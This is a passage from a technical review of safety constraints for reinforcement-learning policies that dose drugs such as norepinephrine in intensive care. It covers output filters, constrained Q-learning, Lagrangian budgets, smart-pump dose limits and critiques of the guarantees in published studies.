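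| Limit (µg/kg/min) | Output (µg/kg/min) | Infusion rate (µg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of 1.0 | 0.90 | 72 |
| Cap of 0.5 | 0.50 | 40 |
| Step limit of 0.1 | 0.40 | 32 |

Only the lower cap affects this patient, but it also becomes the dose for every patient in whom the policy overestimates the benefit of high doses. Developers therefore need a cap that would be acceptable as a recommended dose, which is a stricter requirement than a dose that nobody should exceed.

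The step limit allows the smallest increase, but it only delays the high dose. If the policy keeps selecting 0.90 in each four-hour window, the dose will reach 0.90 at the sixth decision, 20 hours after the first. That delay gives doctors time to notice and intervene. The same limit would raise the dose far too slowly for a patient whose blood pressure was collapsing, because doctors may need to increase the infusion several times within an hour.

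### The per-decision guarantee

Let $A(s)$ be the set of treatments that the rules permit in the recorded state $s$, and let $a$ be the policy's proposal. The filter's output is

$$F(s,a)=\begin{cases} a & \text{if } a\in A(s)\\ b(s) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $b(s)$ is a replacement chosen from $A(s)$. The output always belongs to $A(s)$. If the proposal is permitted, the filter returns it unchanged. If it is forbidden, the filter returns $b(s)$, which is permitted by definition. There are no other cases, so no output breaks a rule.

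This guarantee holds for every recommendation. The proof doesn't depend on the policy or its training data, so the guarantee holds even if the policy is badly trained and the patient is unlike any in the records. A limit on expected cost doesn't provide this guarantee for an individual patient.

The proof assumes that $A(s)$ contains at least one treatment, that the code matches the rule the clinicians approved, and that nothing alters the dose after the check. It covers only action constraints, such as keeping norepinephrine at or below 0.5 µg/kg/min, so it doesn't guarantee that the filter will keep the patient's blood pressure above 60 mmHg.

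### A correct check on a wrong weight

The guarantee applies to the recorded state, which may differ from the patient's real one. Suppose someone weighs the example patient in pounds and enters the result, 176, in a field for kilograms. The policy again proposes 0.90 µg/kg/min, and the filter reduces it to the cap of 0.5. To set the pump, the program multiplies by the recorded weight and gets 88 µg/min. The patient actually weighs 80 kg and so receives 1.1 µg/kg/min, which is more than twice the cap and more than the dose the filter rejected.

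With the step limit of 0.1 µg/kg/min, the result depends on where the program gets the current dose. If it divides the pump's rate of 24 µg/min by the wrong weight, it gets a current dose of about 0.14. The largest permitted increase then brings the infusion to 41.6 µg/min, which is 0.52 µg/kg/min at the patient's real weight. If it reads 0.30 from an earlier chart entry, it will permit 0.40, which brings the infusion to 70.4 µg/min, or 0.88 µg/kg/min at the real weight.

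Recorded patient weights are often unreliable. *Validation of anthropometric-based weight prediction equations among Ugandan adults* cites research showing that many patients are never weighed, including over 98% in one Ugandan study, and links inaccurate weights to dosing errors. Bedridden patients are especially hard to weigh without expensive equipment.

One defence against weight errors is to block recommendations when the recorded weight is implausible for the patient's height or has changed abruptly. Another is to add a cap that doesn't depend on weight. A cap of 60 µg/min would have blocked the recommendation of 88 µg/min.

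A fixed dose cap gives heavier patients a lower maximum dose per kilogram, but this may matter less than it seems. *A Real-World, Multicenter Assessment of Drugs Requiring Weight-Based Calculations* reviewed 857 orders for 11 high-risk infused drugs in 173 intensive-care patients and found that doses did not rise in proportion to weight class.

### Filtering after training or inside the value update

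A filter added after training does not change the policy's action values. In Q-learning, those values are calculated as if the policy can give the best dose in the next state, even if the filter would block that dose. The policy can therefore choose a treatment now because of a follow-up dose it will not be allowed to give.

Suppose a policy controls norepinephrine and vasopressin separately and must either hold norepinephrine steady or add vasopressin, both of which the rules permit. Assume that the first window earns no reward and that there is no discounting. If the policy holds norepinephrine steady, the learner estimates a return of 3 from raising it to 0.90 in the next window, but the cap forbids that dose and the best permitted one would return only 1. If the policy adds vasopressin now, the best next step is permitted and returns 2.

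With a filter added after training, holding steady has a value of 3 and adding vasopressin has a value of 2, so the policy holds steady. In the next window, the filter blocks the dose of 0.90, and the patient gets the outcome worth 1. Every decision obeyed the cap, but adding vasopressin at the start would have obeyed it too and led to a better outcome.

The remedy is to restrict the maximum in the Bellman equation to permitted treatments:

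$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a'\in A(s')}Q(s',a')\Big]$$

Holding steady is now worth 1, and the policy adds vasopressin. *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) uses an abstract example with the same three returns to prove that filtering after Q-learning doesn't always give the best policy under the rules. Its remedy, constrained Q-learning, is different from conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare in the data.

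Kalweit and colleagues developed the method for lane changes in self-driving cars and trained it in simulation and on 147 hours of recorded German motorway traffic. In small test problems, it needed 25% to 90% fewer samples than ordinary Q-learning because it excluded forbidden actions from the search.

The restriction also limits how an offline learner's errors spread. If the network badly overrates a norepinephrine dose of 1.5 µg/kg/min that the cap forbids, the maximum excludes that dose and the error can't spread to earlier states, though errors for doses below the cap still can.

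If developers train the policy with dose limits, they must retrain it whenever a limit changes, whereas they can edit a filter at the output in minutes. A step limit also requires the state to include the current dose, since the permitted range depends on it. The policy still needs the filter when it acts, so it makes sense to train with only the limits that are unlikely to change and enforce every limit at the output.

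### Guideline filters in ventilation and diabetes

Den Hengst, Otten and colleagues (2024), in *Guideline-informed reinforcement learning for mechanical ventilation in critical care*, tried filters in both positions. Their study concerns ventilator settings, not drugs. They encoded treatment guidelines by hand as action and state constraints and learned policies from MIMIC-III, an earlier edition of the intensive-care database.

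Den Hengst and colleagues strictly enforced the action constraints with a filter, applied either to the finished policy or in the value function during learning. For the state constraints, they used reward shaping, which adds reward to steer learning towards the desired conditions. They tested deterministic policies, which always make the same choice in a given state, and stochastic ones, which choose at random with learned probabilities. They compared these policies with the clinicians' recorded decisions and with a policy trained to imitate those decisions.

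Filtering in either position made the policies more likely to take a safe action than the unconstrained ones, which was the measure of safety. The loss in estimated return, which they associated with 90-day survival, was limited. The filtered policies also had lower expected mortality than the clinicians. Reward shaping had no positive effect.

If a safe action is defined as one that the encoded guidelines permit, the gain in safety is almost automatic, because the filter removes all other actions. The small drop in estimated return is more informative, but the evidence for it is weak. The estimate came from fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a network on past records to predict a policy's return, so it can make the same extrapolation errors as the learner.

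The effective sample size, which measures how many records contribute to an estimate, was also low for the learned policies, particularly the deterministic ones. Records provide little information about a policy unless the clinicians made similar choices. If a deterministic policy matched the clinicians on 80% of decisions, independently each time, it would match all 20 decisions in a 20-decision stay only about 1% of the time, or in about 12 of every 1,000 such stays.

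Another ventilator study, *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine* (2024), blocked hazardous settings in policies learned from 1,118 admissions of patients with COVID-19. Of 138,240 policies, 17,182 performed well in a first evaluation, but 44% of those proved suboptimal when the researchers varied the reward used to judge them. Even when a policy's actions are restricted, a poorly chosen reward still determines how it ranks the remaining actions.

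Nambiar and colleagues applied a filter to drug treatment for type 2 diabetes. They used records of 1,302,461 clinic visits by 71,863 patients in Singapore. At each visit the policy chose among 13 options: keep, increase or decrease the current drug doses, or start a drug from one of ten groups. Four rules removed options:

- no biguanides (the group that includes metformin) if estimated kidney filtration is below 30 mL/min/1.73 m²
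- no SGLT2 inhibitors if it is below 45
- no GLP-1 receptor agonists for patients with pancreatitis
- no sulphonylureas over the age of 70

When the policy acts, the filter selects the permitted option with the highest action value. As written, the rules forbid only starting these drugs. A 72-year-old already taking a sulphonylurea could still receive the recommendation "increase doses" without breaking any of the four rules. The filter would still enforce the rules as guaranteed, but the rule's wording would not fully cover the medical concern behind it.

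Before filtering, conservative Q-learning at its most cautious setting satisfied each rule in 98.7–99.7% of the visits where the rule applied. A standard method not designed for offline learning did so in 88.1–94.3% of those visits, and the doctors did so in 98.1–100%. Filtering raises all these figures to 100% by construction.

The filter rarely had to intervene in conservative Q-learning, so it barely changed the estimated return, which went from 3.65 to 3.70. The return of a version trained on data resampled to make rare treatments more common fell from 5.72 to 4.67. These returns are averages over three training runs, and the runs varied too much to show whether filtering helped or harmed. With the filter, the resampled version intensified treatment at 68.5% of visits where blood sugar was above target, down from 76.1%. When the filter blocked a new drug, the next-best option was sometimes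 to add nothing.

Nambiar and colleagues also prove a limit on what filtering can cost. In simplified form, it adds at most

$$\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{1-\gamma}\;p$$

to the policy's shortfall from the best possible return, where $p$ is the probability that the policy proposes a forbidden treatment at any point in a patient's care. The bound supports the intuition that a policy which rarely breaks the rules loses little when a filter enforces them. But it is loose. Their diabetes reward ranges from −6 to 1 per visit, so with a discount factor of 0.99 (assumed here) and $p$ of only 1%, the bound is 7, larger than any of the estimated returns.

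They also trained sepsis policies but applied no constraints to them. Resampling raised these policies' estimated return but also made them recommend the highest fluid and vasopressor doses more often. A cap would have been most useful for these policies, but its effect on them remains untested.

### Evidence from infusion pumps

Hospitals already widely use fixed dose limits in smart infusion pumps, which check the programmed rate against a library of limits for each drug. A hard limit stops the infusion until the nurse changes the rate or leaves the checking mode. A soft limit produces a warning the nurse can override. Many pumps also warn when a new rate differs from the current one by more than a set percentage, which works like a step limit.

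Souza, Mourad and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, analysed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions. Infusions programmed with the limits on produced about 33 alerts per 100. Staff overrode 92.9% of soft-limit alerts and 97.8% of step-change alerts. Hard limits produced only 2.5 alerts per 100 infusions but accounted for 68% of the alerts that led to reprogramming, partly because the study counted every hard-limit alert as leading to reprogramming.

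The study can't show how many overrides were mistakes, because the data did not include the drug or the patient's condition. Many were probably correct, since doctors often make large dose changes on purpose. The data cover one pump platform from 2014 to 2020, and the authors all work for Baxter, a pump manufacturer. Even so, if a dosing policy only warned about high doses, many clinicians would probably dismiss the warnings.

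Hard limits stop some extreme errors. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* examined over 370,000 infusion starts in newborns and infants. The pumps blocked 160 attempts to exceed a hard maximum, some at 7 to 29 times the maximum dose. Staff overrode 79% of the alerts for soft maximums but changed or cancelled 2,093 infusions after such alerts.

Smaller errors often stay within the limits. In *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management*, Kuitunen, Kärkkäinen and colleagues (2022) tested this by programming deliberate errors into pumps at a neonatal intensive care unit in Helsinki. They set each upper limit 10% above the highest usual dose, which gave a limit of 0.55 µg/kg/min for norepinephrine in newborns. They used only soft limits, because intensive care sometimes requires doses above the usual maximum.

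All 32 tenfold errors triggered an alert, as did 38 of the 64 twofold and fivefold errors. A newborn who should receive norepinephrine at 0.1 µg/kg/min could receive 0.5 µg/kg/min, five times as much, without an alert. When the researchers entered one drug's rate for another, only 24 of 98 errors triggered an alert. A cap can detect only doses that would be too high for any patient it covers, so it misses many that are wrong for a particular patient.

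*Errors and discrepancies in the administration of intravenous infusions* (Lyons, Furniss and colleagues, 2018) reports errors in 10.3% of infusions given with smart pumps and 10.8% of those given without, based on 2,008 infusions observed in 16 English hospital trusts. The hospitals did not assign pumps at random, so the comparison doesn't establish that the pumps' dose limits had no effect. But many of the errors involved expired drugs, wrong start times or infusions that nobody had ordered, which a dose limit can't detect.

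*Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)* describes an earlier study in which Husch and colleagues saw errors that included 37 wrong rates and 14 wrong medications. They estimated that stand-alone smart pumps would have prevented only one of all the errors they saw.

A pump can serve as a second check on a dosing policy only if its information is independent of the policy's. If staff copy the recorded weight of 176 kg into the pump, the pump's per-kilogram limit will allow the same overdose.

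### What fixed limits miss

A cap does not protect against underdosing. The example patient's blood pressure is already too low at 58 mmHg, yet both caps would allow the policy to cut norepinephrine from 0.30 to 0.05 µg/kg/min. The step limit would only slow the cut, to 0.20. Underdosing is a realistic danger, since several earlier sepsis policies recommended minimal doses for the sickest patients.

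The usual protection against underdosing is a minimum dose. Infusion pumps can have lower limits as well as upper ones, and one of the six decimal-point errors that Kuitunen and colleagues found in hospital reports set an infusion at a tenth of its intended rate. For norepinephrine, a fixed minimum would be wrong for patients who no longer need the drug. A rule that the dose may not fall while the pressure is below 60 mmHg would work better, and it would hold the example patient at 0.30 µg/kg/min. A cap can also cause underdosing. A cap of 0.5 µg/kg/min would probably have blocked some of the high doses that patients in the earlier sepsis records needed.

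Limits are also difficult to set because patients differ in the doses they tolerate. A norepinephrine dose that one patient tolerates may disturb another's heart rhythm or cut off blood flow to the fingers. In the Helsinki study, a single fentanyl limit of 2.2 µg/kg/h applied to all babies, although the highest usual dose of this opioid was 1 µg/kg/h for those born before 37 weeks and 2 µg/kg/h for those born later. A premature baby could therefore receive twice the highest usual dose without an alert. Developers can set separate limits for subgroups to catch that error, but each limit relies on another recorded fact that may be wrong, and small subgroups provide little evidence for choosing a number.

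Separate caps also do not limit the combined effect of several drugs. Suppose norepinephrine and epinephrine, another vasopressor, each have a cap of 0.5 µg/kg/min. A patient could receive 0.4 µg/kg/min of each without exceeding either cap, although the total is 0.8 µg/kg/min when the two count equally, as they do in common conversions. A cap on the total would limit the combined dose, but it requires data on every vasopressor the patient is receiving, including those the policy does not control.

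Adding rules to cover these cases makes it more likely that some patient will have no permitted treatment. *Efficient Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Acceptance-Rejection Method and Augmented MDPs* (2025) makes the standard assumption that every state has at least one permitted action. That assumption can easily fail in a hospital. Suppose a patient arrives already receiving norepinephrine at 0.70 µg/kg/min, and the hospital caps the dose at 0.5 and limits each change to 0.1. The step limit permits 0.60 to 0.80, so no dose satisfies both rules.

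Software that applies the rules in sequence may hide the conflict. If it applies the cap first and then the step limit, it outputs 0.60, which exceeds the cap. In the opposite order it outputs 0.50, a drop of 0.20 that exceeds the step limit. The filter therefore has to test whether any permitted dose exists before it looks for a replacement.

When no permitted dose exists, the program should make no recommendation, show the clinician which rules conflict and leave the decision to them. The program then breaks no rule, but the pump will keep running at 0.70 until somebody responds. The hospital has to decide who must respond and how quickly. If handovers are frequent, clinicians may also treat them as they did the pump alerts. Developers can estimate the number of handovers in advance by running the filter on past records and counting the decisions for which it finds no permitted dose.

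## Building constraints into training

Building constraints into training lets the learner estimate the violations each dose leads to, as well as the rewards. This addresses two problems with adding a filter after training: the policy doesn't plan around the limits, and the filter can't enforce a state constraint such as a minimum blood pressure. The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process, which gives each rule a cost function and a budget.

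### A price for each violation

The Lagrangian method, the standard approach to such problems, turns the constraint into a price. Let $J_r(\pi)$ be a policy's expected total reward, $J_c(\pi)$ its expected total cost and $d$ the budget. The method solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\; J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big)$$

where $\lambda$ is the price of one unit of cost. If a policy exceeds the budget, the bracket is positive, and a large enough $\lambda$ pushes the expression as low as one likes, so that policy can't be the maximum. If a policy stays within the budget, the minimum is at $\lambda=0$ and only the reward remains. The solution is therefore the best policy among those that respect the budget.

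For a fixed price, the term $\lambda d$ is the same for every policy, so the learner only has to maximise $J_r-\lambda J_c$. It keeps two estimates for each dose. The reward value $Q_r(s,a)$ is the expected total reward after giving dose $a$ in state $s$, and the cost value $Q_c(s,a)$ is the expected total cost. It then chooses

$$a=\arg\max_a\;\big[\,Q_r(s,a)-\lambda\,Q_c(s,a)\,\big]$$

After each round of training, the learner compares the policy's estimated cost with the budget and adjusts the price by a step size $\eta$:

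$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(J_c-d)\big)$$

The price rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under.

Suppose the learner has these estimates for two norepinephrine doses for the example patient (all numbers are invented):

| Dose (µg/kg/min) | Reward value | Cost value | Score at λ = 0.10 | Score at λ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.590 | 0.560 |
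| 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.575 | 0.570 |

The scores are equal when $0.62-0.30\lambda=0.58-0.05\lambda$, which gives $\lambda=0.16$. Below that price the policy recommends 0.90, and above it 0.40.

If every patient resembles this one, the cost limit is 0.10 and the step size is 0.5, the Lagrange multiplier never settles. When it is zero, the policy recommends a dose of 0.90. The cost of that dose is 0.20 over the limit, so the multiplier rises to 0.10. The policy still recommends 0.90, so the multiplier rises to 0.20 and the policy switches to a dose of 0.40. The cost is now 0.05 under the limit, so the multiplier falls by 0.025 each round until it drops below 0.16 and the policy switches back. The policy eventually repeats a cycle of four rounds at 0.40 and one at 0.90, with an average cost of exactly 0.10.

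The cycle reflects the fact that the best policy under this budget is random. It gives one patient in five a dose of 0.90 and the other four 0.40, because leaving any of the budget unused would lower the expected reward. Few clinicians would accept a system that randomly gives identical patients different doses. Developers can avoid this by keeping the penalty weight above 0.16, so that everyone gets 0.40. This lowers the expected reward only from 0.588 to 0.580.

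### A fixed penalty for abrupt changes

A simpler approach is to fix the penalty $\lambda$ before training and subtract $\lambda c$ from the reward, which has the same effect as the Lagrangian method with $\lambda$ held constant. But the developer has to guess $\lambda$. In the example, a penalty of 0.10 leaves the dose at 0.90 and a penalty of 0.20 lowers it to 0.40, and the developer can't tell before training which will happen. The right penalty also depends on the scale of the reward. Doubling every reward would move the penalty at which the dose drops from 0.16 to 0.32. A budget has a clinical meaning that a penalty lacks, since a doctor can say how many violations per hundred patients would be tolerable.

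In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020) used a fixed penalty to discourage sudden changes in vasopressor dose. They first retrained an earlier sepsis policy on MIMIC-III and checked it for such changes. The policy chose among five vasopressor levels, represented by their median doses (0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786 µg/kg/min). The largest possible change was 0.786 µg/kg/min, from no drug to the highest level or back.

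They then made two alterations. They added the change from the previous dose to the patient's state, and they added a penalty to the training loss, the error that the network learns to reduce:

$$\lambda_2\,\max\big(|V_{\text{change}}|-0.75,\;0\big)$$

Here $V_{\text{change}}$ is the recommended dose minus the previous one, and $\lambda_2$ is a fixed weight. The results on 2,160 test patients were:

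| | Clinicians | Original policy | Modified policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a change of 0.786 | 2.6% | 35% | 7.87% |
| Share of time on a vasopressor | 15% | 38% | 24% |
| Estimated value | 7.16 | 10.9 | 8.07 |

The modified policy made the largest jump in far fewer patients, though still in three times as many as the clinicians did. It also lost about three-quarters of the original policy's estimated advantage over the clinicians. Some of that advantage may not have been real, since the original policy may have overestimated the benefit of rare high doses.

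The penalty covers very few dose changes. A jump from 0.04 to 0.786 goes unpenalised because the change, 0.746, is just under the threshold. The increase from 0.30 to 0.90 proposed for the example patient also goes unpenalised. The current dose of 0.30 belongs to the level with a median of 0.27, and 0.90 belongs to the top level, with a median of 0.786, so the recorded change is only 0.516. Jia and colleagues plotted the largest change for each patient and describe the modified policy's recommendations as much smoother overall, but they report a rate only for the one jump they penalised.

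It is also unclear how much the penalty contributed. As printed, the penalty depends on which of the five levels has the highest estimated value. A tiny adjustment to the network almost never changes which level that is, so gradient descent, the procedure that trains the network, cannot use the penalty to improve it. The extra state variable could account for much of the gain, but the study did not test the two changes separately.

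A Lagrangian version could have set the limit on violations near the clinicians' own rate of 2.6% and raised the penalty weight until the policy met it. The developers would not have had to guess the weight, but they would still have had to decide which changes count as violations.

### What an average allows

Meeting a budget guarantees a limit on violations in expectation, meaning on average over patients. A budget of 0.1 violations per patient allows about 100 violations among 1,000 patients, however they are distributed.

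Nothing in the training objective spreads violations evenly across patients. The policy accepts a violation wherever the reward gained per unit of constraint cost exceeds the penalty weight. For the example patient, the higher dose gains 0.04 in reward for 0.25 in cost, a ratio of 0.16. If a sicker patient stood to gain 0.10 for the same cost, the ratio would be 0.40, and the policy would still recommend the high dose at a penalty weight of 0.30. Violations can therefore concentrate in the patients for whom high doses look most valuable, and those patients may also tolerate high doses worst.

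A limit on the average cost per patient also limits how many patients can have a violation. If the cost counts violations without discounting, each affected patient adds at least 1 to the total, so a budget of 0.1 means that at most 10% of patients have any violation. A developer who wants at least 99% of patients to have none can set the budget at 0.01, but this doesn't guarantee that any particular patient will have none.

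In offline learning, the average cost is only an estimate. Suppose few records contain a dose of 0.90, and the learner estimates its cost value as 0.10 when the truth is 0.30. The policy then appears to meet a budget of 0.10, so the penalty weight never rises, and real patients experience three times the permitted cost. These errors don't cancel out, because the learner tends to select doses whose cost it has underestimated or whose reward it has overestimated. Some offline methods raise the estimated cost of rare doses to counter this bias.

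Adjusting the penalty weight also requires a new estimate, after every round, of how much the policy violates the constraints, and each estimate is an off-policy evaluation with its own errors. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, treat training as a game in which one player chooses the policy and the other sets the penalty weight. They prove that this approach comes close to the best constrained policy, provided the offline learner it uses is close to optimal. That condition is hard to meet with medical records, where the offline learner is usually the weak point. They also offer a practical version that avoids off-policy evaluation.

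### State limits in a learned patient model

Yan and colleagues combined limits on the patient's condition with protection against thin data in OGSRL, the sepsis policy whose oxygen and urine limits have a doubtful basis in the guidelines it cites. They used 18,923 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III, in four-hour windows from 24 hours before the estimated onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it. The policy sets a fluid volume and a maximum vasopressor dose for each window. Training has four steps:

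1. Learn which combinations of state and treatment the records cover. The resulting classifier, which Yan and colleagues call the guardian, rejects combinations where the density of past records is too low.
2. Build a model of the patient. Given a state and a treatment, it finds the most similar past cases and predicts the next state from what happened to them.
3. Assign a cost to breaking the oxygen limit or the urine limit, and to any combination that the guardian rejects.
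4. Train the policy on simulated patients with constrained policy optimisation, an algorithm that restricts each update to changes it predicts will keep the expected costs within their budgets.

The guardian applies to patient states as well as treatments. Conservative Q-learning addresses only rare doses, but a series of individually common doses can still bring a patient into a condition that the records barely cover, after which the learner's predictions are unreliable. Yan and colleagues borrowed the idea of constraining states from control engineering, where designers often require a system's whole path to stay in a region where its model is reliable.

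They compared OGSRL with versions that lacked one of its parts and with conservative Q-learning:

| Policy | Agreement with clinicians | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | – | 6.32% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 78.9% | 4.86% |
| Conservative Q-learning with guardian | 90.9% | 5.53% |
| Patient model, state limits only | 0.004% | Not available |
| Patient model, guardian only | 57.1% | 2.32% |
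| OGSRL (patient model, guardian and state limits) | 54.9% | 1.38% |

In simulation, the version with state limits but no guardian reduced the number of states that broke the oxygen and urine limits, but it changed the fluid volume by an average of 49,200 units from one window to the next, compared with 648 for clinicians. If the units are millilitres, as the clinicians' figure suggests, the average change was about 49 litres every four hours. No patient could survive that, but the learned model could not predict this because its training data contained no similar cases. A policy can therefore satisfy a state constraint in a learned model by choosing treatments that the training data don't cover.

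The guardian corrected this, and most of the apparent reduction in mortality appeared when it was added. Adding the state limits lowered estimated mortality from 2.32% to 1.38%, but each figure had a standard deviation of about 0.5 percentage points over five runs. For conservative Q-learning, the guardian increased agreement with clinicians but slightly raised estimated mortality.

The comparison of 1.38% with 6.32% estimated mortality is weak evidence that the policy would save lives. Estimated mortality is the share of simulated patients who reach a "dead" state before the simulation ends. The simulated courses last about 20 windows, or just over three days, so later deaths don't count. The simulator also looks up similar past cases, as the training model does. If a few patients happened to survive an unusual treatment, that treatment will look good in both training and testing.

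The policy also lacks two facts that any doctor would want: the patient's blood pressure and current vasopressor dose. Yan and colleagues chose state variables for their correlation with the SOFA score, and neither fact is among the 13 they kept. The example patient, with a pressure of 58 mmHg and a dose of 0.30 µg/kg/min, would get the same vasopressor recommendation as a patient with the same 13 values and a pressure of 85 mmHg. Nobody could write a rule against abrupt dose changes for this policy either, because its state doesn't include the current dose.

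Total reward was 51% higher than the clinicians', but the reward is 1 divided by the SOFA score. A fall in the score from 2 to 1 therefore adds 0.5 to the reward, while a fall from 12 to 10 adds less than 0.02, even though it matters far more to a critically ill patient.

### What the theorems guarantee

Yan and colleagues also prove a high-probability guarantee in their main theorem. Roughly, if their assumptions hold and developers tighten each budget by a large enough margin, the policy will meet the original budgets in real patients with probability at least $1-2\beta-4\delta$. Here $\beta$ is the permitted chance that a patient's course leaves the region the data cover, and $\delta$ is the permitted chance that the estimates miss their error bounds. If both are 1%, the probability is at least 94%. The guarantee still concerns an average cost, so it does not mean that 94% of patients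 will be free of violations.

The argument begins with the guardian. In theory, the guardian is a region bounded by a polynomial, chosen to be as small as possible while leaving out at most a fraction $\alpha_c$ of the recorded combinations. Theorem 1 bounds the probability that this region extends beyond what the data really support. The preprint prints the bound as

$$\exp\big(-2N^2(\alpha_c-\alpha)\big)$$

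where $N$ is the number of recorded combinations and $\alpha$ is a fraction smaller than $\alpha_c$. The proof in its appendix arrives at a different expression:

$$\exp\big(-2N(\alpha_c-\alpha)^2\big)$$

Hoeffding's inequality, the standard result used in the proof, gives the second form. With $\alpha_c-\alpha=0.01$ and a 5% chance of failure, the printed bound requires 13 records, while the derived one requires about 15,000. The preprint also uses the printed form in its formula for the necessary sample size. The error makes no practical difference at this setting because the dataset has more than 15,000 stays, which is enough even if each stay counts as only one record.

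Another step in the proof is harder to repair. Yan and colleagues show that the learned region has no greater volume than a region known to lie within the data, and conclude that the learned region lies inside that one. This doesn't follow, because a small circle can lie entirely outside a larger one. They also use an argument they call heuristic to link staying within the data in the learned model to doing so in real patients.

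Even if every step held, the required margin would be enormous. It has to cover the error in the estimated cost, which the theorem bounds by the sum of two terms:

$$\varepsilon_k=\frac{c_{\max}\,(\gamma-\gamma^{H+2})\,C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(h^{\zeta}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N\,h^{2n+m}}}\right),\qquad \varepsilon_H=\frac{\gamma^{H+1}(2-\gamma)\,c_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The first term is the error from learning the patient model. The bandwidth $h$ controls how widely the model draws on neighbouring records, $n$ and $m$ are the numbers of state and treatment variables, and $c_{\max}$ is the largest cost in one window. The constants $C$ and $\zeta$ describe how smooth the true probabilities are, with $\zeta$ at most 1. The second term accounts for what might happen after $H$ windows, when the patient may have left the region covered by the data.

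OGSRL has 13 state variables and 2 treatment variables, so the exponent $2n+m$ is 28. If each of the 18,923 stays contributes 18 windows, there are about 340,000 transitions. With an assumed bandwidth of 0.5 and $\delta=0.05$, the square root is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log 20}{340{,}000\times 0.5^{28}}}\approx 49$$

The theorem then multiplies this by the fraction in front. With a discount factor of 0.99 (also assumed), a maximum cost of 1 per window and $H=18$, that fraction is about 1,700 times $C$. The total discounted cost cannot exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative unless $C$ is tiny. Reducing the square root to 0.1 would require about 80 billion transitions.

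Changing the bandwidth doesn't help enough. A wider one shrinks the square root but increases $h^{\zeta}$, and the sum never falls below about 0.87. The second term is a problem even with unlimited data. At the same settings it is about 8,300, and it would fall below 1 only if patients stayed in the covered region for more than 900 windows, or about five months.

The number of variables is the main obstacle to learning the patient model. With two state variables and one drug, the exponent would be 5 and the square root would be about 0.017. Such a guarantee is therefore more plausible for a very simple dosing problem than for sepsis.

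The theorems also describe a different system from the one tested. They assume a polynomial guardian and a patient model based on kernel density estimation, which averages over nearby records. The experiments replaced the polynomial with a density threshold and the patient model with a nearest-neighbour lookup. Yan and colleagues present these as practical approximations, which is reasonable for an experiment, but the probabilities in the theorems don't automatically apply to the tested system.

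### Data support and guideline compliance

Yan and colleagues describe the guardian as a data-driven proxy for clinical knowledge, because the records reflect what clinicians did. But keeping a policy close to the records is a different requirement from making it obey a guideline. A study in children illustrates the difference, because its only constraint concerns the data.

Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) is life support in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. In *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data*, Golivand Darvishvand, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on just over 6,000 hours of records from 78 children. Every hour, the policy chooses whether to raise, lower or maintain each of four settings, such as the machine's blood flow.

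The researchers grouped similar patient states into clusters and counted how often clinicians had taken each action in each cluster. An action is supported if its count reaches a threshold, and they tried thresholds of 5, 10 and 15. The policy may shift probability only between supported actions. Suppose that in one cluster clinicians maintained the blood flow 60 times, lowered it 36 times and raised it 4 times. Raising it is unsupported, so it keeps the clinicians' probability of 4%. The other 96% goes to whichever of the two supported actions has the higher estimated value.

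Adding the constraint reduced the method's disagreement with clinicians by 71%. The constrained policy also had a higher estimated value than a policy that only imitated clinicians. With so few patients, the constraint is a sensible precaution against extrapolation.

It doesn't implement any medical rule, though. If clinicians raised the flow by mistake in those 4 cases, the policy will repeat the mistake 4% of the time. If they had made the mistake 15 times, that action would count as supported at every threshold, and the policy could choose it every time. Clinical target ranges, such as an oxygen saturation of 92–100%, enter only through the reward, with clinician-assigned weights. The policy can therefore let a measurement leave its range whenever the expected gain in the rest of the reward is large enough.

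A data constraint can also block treatment that a guideline supports. If a new edition recommends starting a drug earlier than doctors used to, the records will contain few early starts, and the constraint will keep the policy close to the old practice. A guideline constraint, on the other hand, may permit a dose for which the learner has no evidence in similar patients. Developers need both constraints and need to report compliance with each separately, because a policy that stays within the data 99% of the time may still break the guideline often.

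*Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (Tumay, Sun and colleagues) applies a similar guardian to weaning patients off devices that support the heart. The paper reports a reward 28% higher than that of other offline methods on real and synthetic data. As with OGSRL, a higher reward doesn't show that the policy complies with a guideline.

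### Rules about sequences of doses

The cost functions described so far score one decision at a time, but some clinical rules concern the order of events. For example, a hospital might require vasopressin after two consecutive increases in norepinephrine. Checking whether a policy has broken that rule requires looking at more than one decision.

Temporal logic is a formal language for such rules. It adds operators for time to ordinary logic, including $G$ ("always"), $F$ ("eventually"), $X$ ("in the next step") and $U$ ("until"). If $u$ means that norepinephrine rises in a window and $v$ means that vasopressin is running, the rule becomes

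$$G\big((u\wedge X\,u)\rightarrow X\,N\,v\big)$$

In words, whenever norepinephrine rises in one window and again in the next, vasopressin must be running in the window after that. The operator $N$ ("weak next") applies only if there is a further window. If $X$ were used instead, a patient who left intensive care straight after the second increase would count as violating the rule.

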